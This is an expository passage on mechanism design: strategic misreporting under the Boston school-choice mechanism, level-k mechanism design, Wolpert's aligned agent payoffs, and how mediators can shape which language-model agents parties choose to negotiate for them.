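Suppose three students all prefer North to East and East to West, and each school has one seat. Dana has the highest priority at North, and Eli has priority over Fay at East. If all three list their true preferences, Dana gets North, Eli gets East and Fay gets West. But if Fay lists East first, East admits her before it considers Eli, who listed North first, and he ends up at West. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez reproduce advice to families to find a less popular school as a "safe" second choice.

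Pathak and Sönmez analyse a mix of sincere students, who list their true preferences, and sophisticated students, who play a best response. Under the Boston mechanism, sincere students in effect lose their priority to sophisticated ones, as Eli lost his to Fay. They compare this with the student-optimal stable mechanism, under which schools assign seats only provisionally, so Eli could apply to East after North rejected him and displace Fay. No student can gain by misreporting under the student-optimal stable mechanism. Every sophisticated student does at least as well in the best equilibrium of the Boston mechanism as under the student-optimal stable one.

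Boston's school committee voted to switch to the student-optimal stable mechanism in June 2005. According to Pathak, the harm to less sophisticated families was a key factor.

The advantage of sophistication is less certain when many students have the same priority. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) show that in large random markets of this kind, many sincere and many sophisticated students may prefer the Boston mechanism, while many of each may prefer the alternative. Some groups may even benefit from being sincere if others know they are. For example, students who know that someone else will list North first may apply elsewhere.

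Pathak and Sönmez's distinction between sincere and sophisticated students fits the definition based on nested sets of strategies. A sincere student has one strategy, and a sophisticated student can submit any list, including the sincere one.

### Designing for a particular level of reasoning

A designer can also try to predict the effect of ability instead of limiting it. The level-*k* model from the guessing game is a common choice when the participants are inexperienced. *Level-k Mechanism Design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2016) discusses an example in which a buyer with value *v* submits a bid and a seller with cost *c* submits an ask. The value and the cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the average of the two.

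Level-0 traders name a random number from 0 to 1. A level-1 buyer therefore expects a random ask, so a bid of *b* brings an average payoff of *vb* − 3*b*²/4, which is highest at *b* = 2*v*/3. By the same reasoning, a level-1 seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/3. Except at extreme values, level-2 traders bid 2*v*/3 + 1/9 and ask 2*c*/3 + 2/9. These formulas imply the following results, with truthful traders and the standard equilibrium for comparison:

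| Traders | Lowest *v* − *c* at which they trade | Share of pairs that trade | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Both level 1 | 1/2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| One at each level | 1/3 | 22% | 74% |
| Both level 2 | About 1/6 | 34% | 92% |
| In equilibrium | 1/4 | 28% | 84% |

A designer who expected level-2 traders would forecast 92 percent of the possible gains, but would get only 50 percent if the traders were at level 1. An auction that Vincent Crawford and colleagues constructed in 2009 can guarantee the seller arbitrarily high revenue if both bidders reason to an odd level, but it earns nothing otherwise.

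de Clippel and colleagues therefore ask what a designer can achieve without knowing the levels. They require the outcome to depend only on the participants' preferences and information, whatever combination of levels turns up, and they allow for at least levels 1 and 2. They prove that the outcome must then be one that truthful reporting could also produce in equilibrium. So a designer who cannot rule out either level gains no extra freedom from the participants' limited reasoning.

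In the main step of the proof, a level-2 buyer plays a best response to level-1 sellers and, by assumption, gets the outcome the designer intended for her value. She could instead have acted like a buyer with some other value and got the outcome intended for that buyer. Because she chose a best response, she cannot prefer that outcome. The same argument applies to every value, so no buyer would gain by lying if everyone simply reported their values.

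This does not hold for two traders who are both at level 1. A buyer with a value of 0.5 bids 1/3, which gives her no chance of a gain. She would profit by bidding 0.5, as a buyer with a value of 0.75 does. Her low bid is a best response only to the random seller she imagines. A designer who knew that everybody was at level 1 could rely on this mistake, but de Clippel and colleagues doubt that designers can know this. The same person may reason to different depths in different mechanisms.

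*Mechanism design with level-k types* reaches a more optimistic result. It proves that a buyer and a seller can trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, even if the designer is unsure what each believes about the other's level. The results may differ because de Clippel and colleagues require a single outcome, including the price, for each pair of value and cost. They show that their restriction can disappear when a designer accepts more than one outcome. Level-*k* design may also be less sensitive to small errors in the designer's model. de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2023), in *Continuous level-k mechanism design*, find that allowing for such errors makes equilibrium-based design very demanding but adds almost nothing to the requirements of level-*k* design.

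Level-*k* design defines a participant's ability by how many steps of prediction they carry out, not by what they earn. As in the guessing game, a higher level is not always an advantage.

### Choosing what the agents try to achieve

Unlike an auctioneer, who cannot change what bidders want, someone who builds learning programs can set the programs' goals. Wolpert and Tumer note that this removes the need for mechanisms that elicit honesty, such as auctions. They ask which private payoffs will lead the agents to a high value of the designer's overall goal, *G*.

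One requirement is that each agent's private payoff be aligned with *G*. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, calls a system factored if each agent's move ranks at the same percentile for its private payoff as for *G*. He proves that this holds exactly when any change in one agent's move, with the others fixed, raises both that agent's payoff and *G*, lowers both or leaves both the same. In a factored system, the Nash equilibria are the points where no single agent can raise *G*, although several agents might still raise it by moving together.

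The other requirement is learnability, which means that an agent's own move should have a large effect on its payoff compared with the variation that the other agents cause. Giving every agent *G* as its payoff satisfies the first requirement but often fails the second. Suppose there are 50 pairs of cars like the two that choose between the motorway and the beachfront. If *G* is the total payoff of all 100 cars, a car that switches roads changes *G* by 2 or 8. When the other 49 pairs choose at random, they cause *G* to vary with a standard deviation of about 23, so a car has trouble telling whether its own choice helped.

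Subtracting anything that the agent's own move does not affect leaves the payoff aligned with *G*. The aristocrat utility subtracts the average value of *G* over all the moves the agent could have made, with the others' moves fixed. Under certain approximations, this is the most learnable payoff of its kind. Everything outside the car's own pair cancels out, which leaves:

| Other car in the pair | Pair's total if this car takes the motorway | Pair's total if it takes the beachfront | Aristocrat utility of the motorway | Aristocrat utility of the beachfront |
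|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 6 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| Beachfront | 8 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Each car now does best by taking the road that the other does not, so the pair earns 8 in total. With their original payoffs, both cars took the motorway and the total was 6.

The average can be hard to compute, so Wolpert and colleagues also use a simpler version, the wonderful life utility. It subtracts the value *G* would have if the agent had made one fixed move. They tested it on a packing problem in which 20 agents each chose a bin for one item and the goal was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, the agents used 3.3 bins on average with the wonderful life utility and 7.8 when each was rewarded according to the overall goal. The learning method was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the rewards. Simulated annealing, a standard search method that needs no learning agents,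 used 6.0.

A second-price auction does something similar through payments. A winner who values the object at $10 and pays $8 gains $2. If the bids are truthful, her presence also adds $2 to the total value, since the object would otherwise go to someone who values it at $8. But alignment alone does not ensure good results. In another experiment, agents chose music formats, and the fixed move was either to choose no format, as in the economic approach, or to choose them all. Both versions were aligned with *G*, but the one that used no format did much worse.

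The percentile makes this approach utility-based, so the designer does not need to know how the agents reason. But the designer must be able to calculate what *G* would have been if an agent had moved differently, which is easier with bins than with a real economy.

### When people choose agents to act for them

Wolpert's approach assumes that one designer controls all the agents, but companies and individuals who use language models to bid and bargain for them each choose their own. Strategy-proof rules might make this choice matter less. In Mammadli and colleagues' experiment, the models' scores differed much less in the second-price auction, which has a dominant strategy, than in Cournot duopoly. This is only suggestive, because scores in the two games are based on different payoffs, and scores varied even less in Colonel Blotto, which has no dominant strategy.

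Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that the choice of agents is itself a game, because how well an agent does depends on which agents the others choose. In one of their examples, two parties negotiate a contract through agents. Each picks a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The payoffs, net of the agents' costs and with the first party's listed first, are:

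| Second party's choice | First party picks the strong model | First party picks the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap model | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Strong model with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first party always does best with a cheap model, and the second always does best with a cheap model and the tool, so each earns 3.90. Both would earn more if they used strong models without the tool. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose mediators that change this game before the agents meet. For example, a platform that banned the tool would raise the parties' total earnings from 7.80 to 8.47, but both would still choose cheap models, and the second would earn 3.85, slightly less than before.

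A mediator can also promise payments that it never has to make. Suppose two parties must choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. The first party earns 5 and the second earns 3 if both choose language. They earn 3 and 5 respectively if both choose the structured format, and each loses 2 if their choices differ. The mediator promises 8 to any party that chooses language while the other does not. Language then becomes the dominant choice for both parties, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing. This restores the advantage of strategy-proofness, since neither party has to predict the other's choice.

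Madmon and Tennenholtz also use results from bargaining between 13 language models. In equilibrium, one party chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total payoff of about 0.073. Restricting both parties to Google's Gemini models, except Gemini 1.5 Flash, raises the total by 11 percent. If Gemini 1.5 Flash is also allowed, there is a second equilibrium in which both parties use it and earn less in total than they did without the restriction. Recommending pairs of models and offering vouchers to parties that follow the recommendation raises the total by about 30 percent, or 0.022, at an expected voucher cost of 0.007.

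These calculations treat average payoffs from past matches, a utility-based measure of the agents, as exact, and the models are several generations old. The approach also still assumes ability, but in the people who choose the agents, who must know the whole table of payoffs and play an equilibrium. A company that overestimates how well its favourite model bargains may choose a different agent from the one the mediator expects, and the vouchers may then steer the parties to a worse pair.
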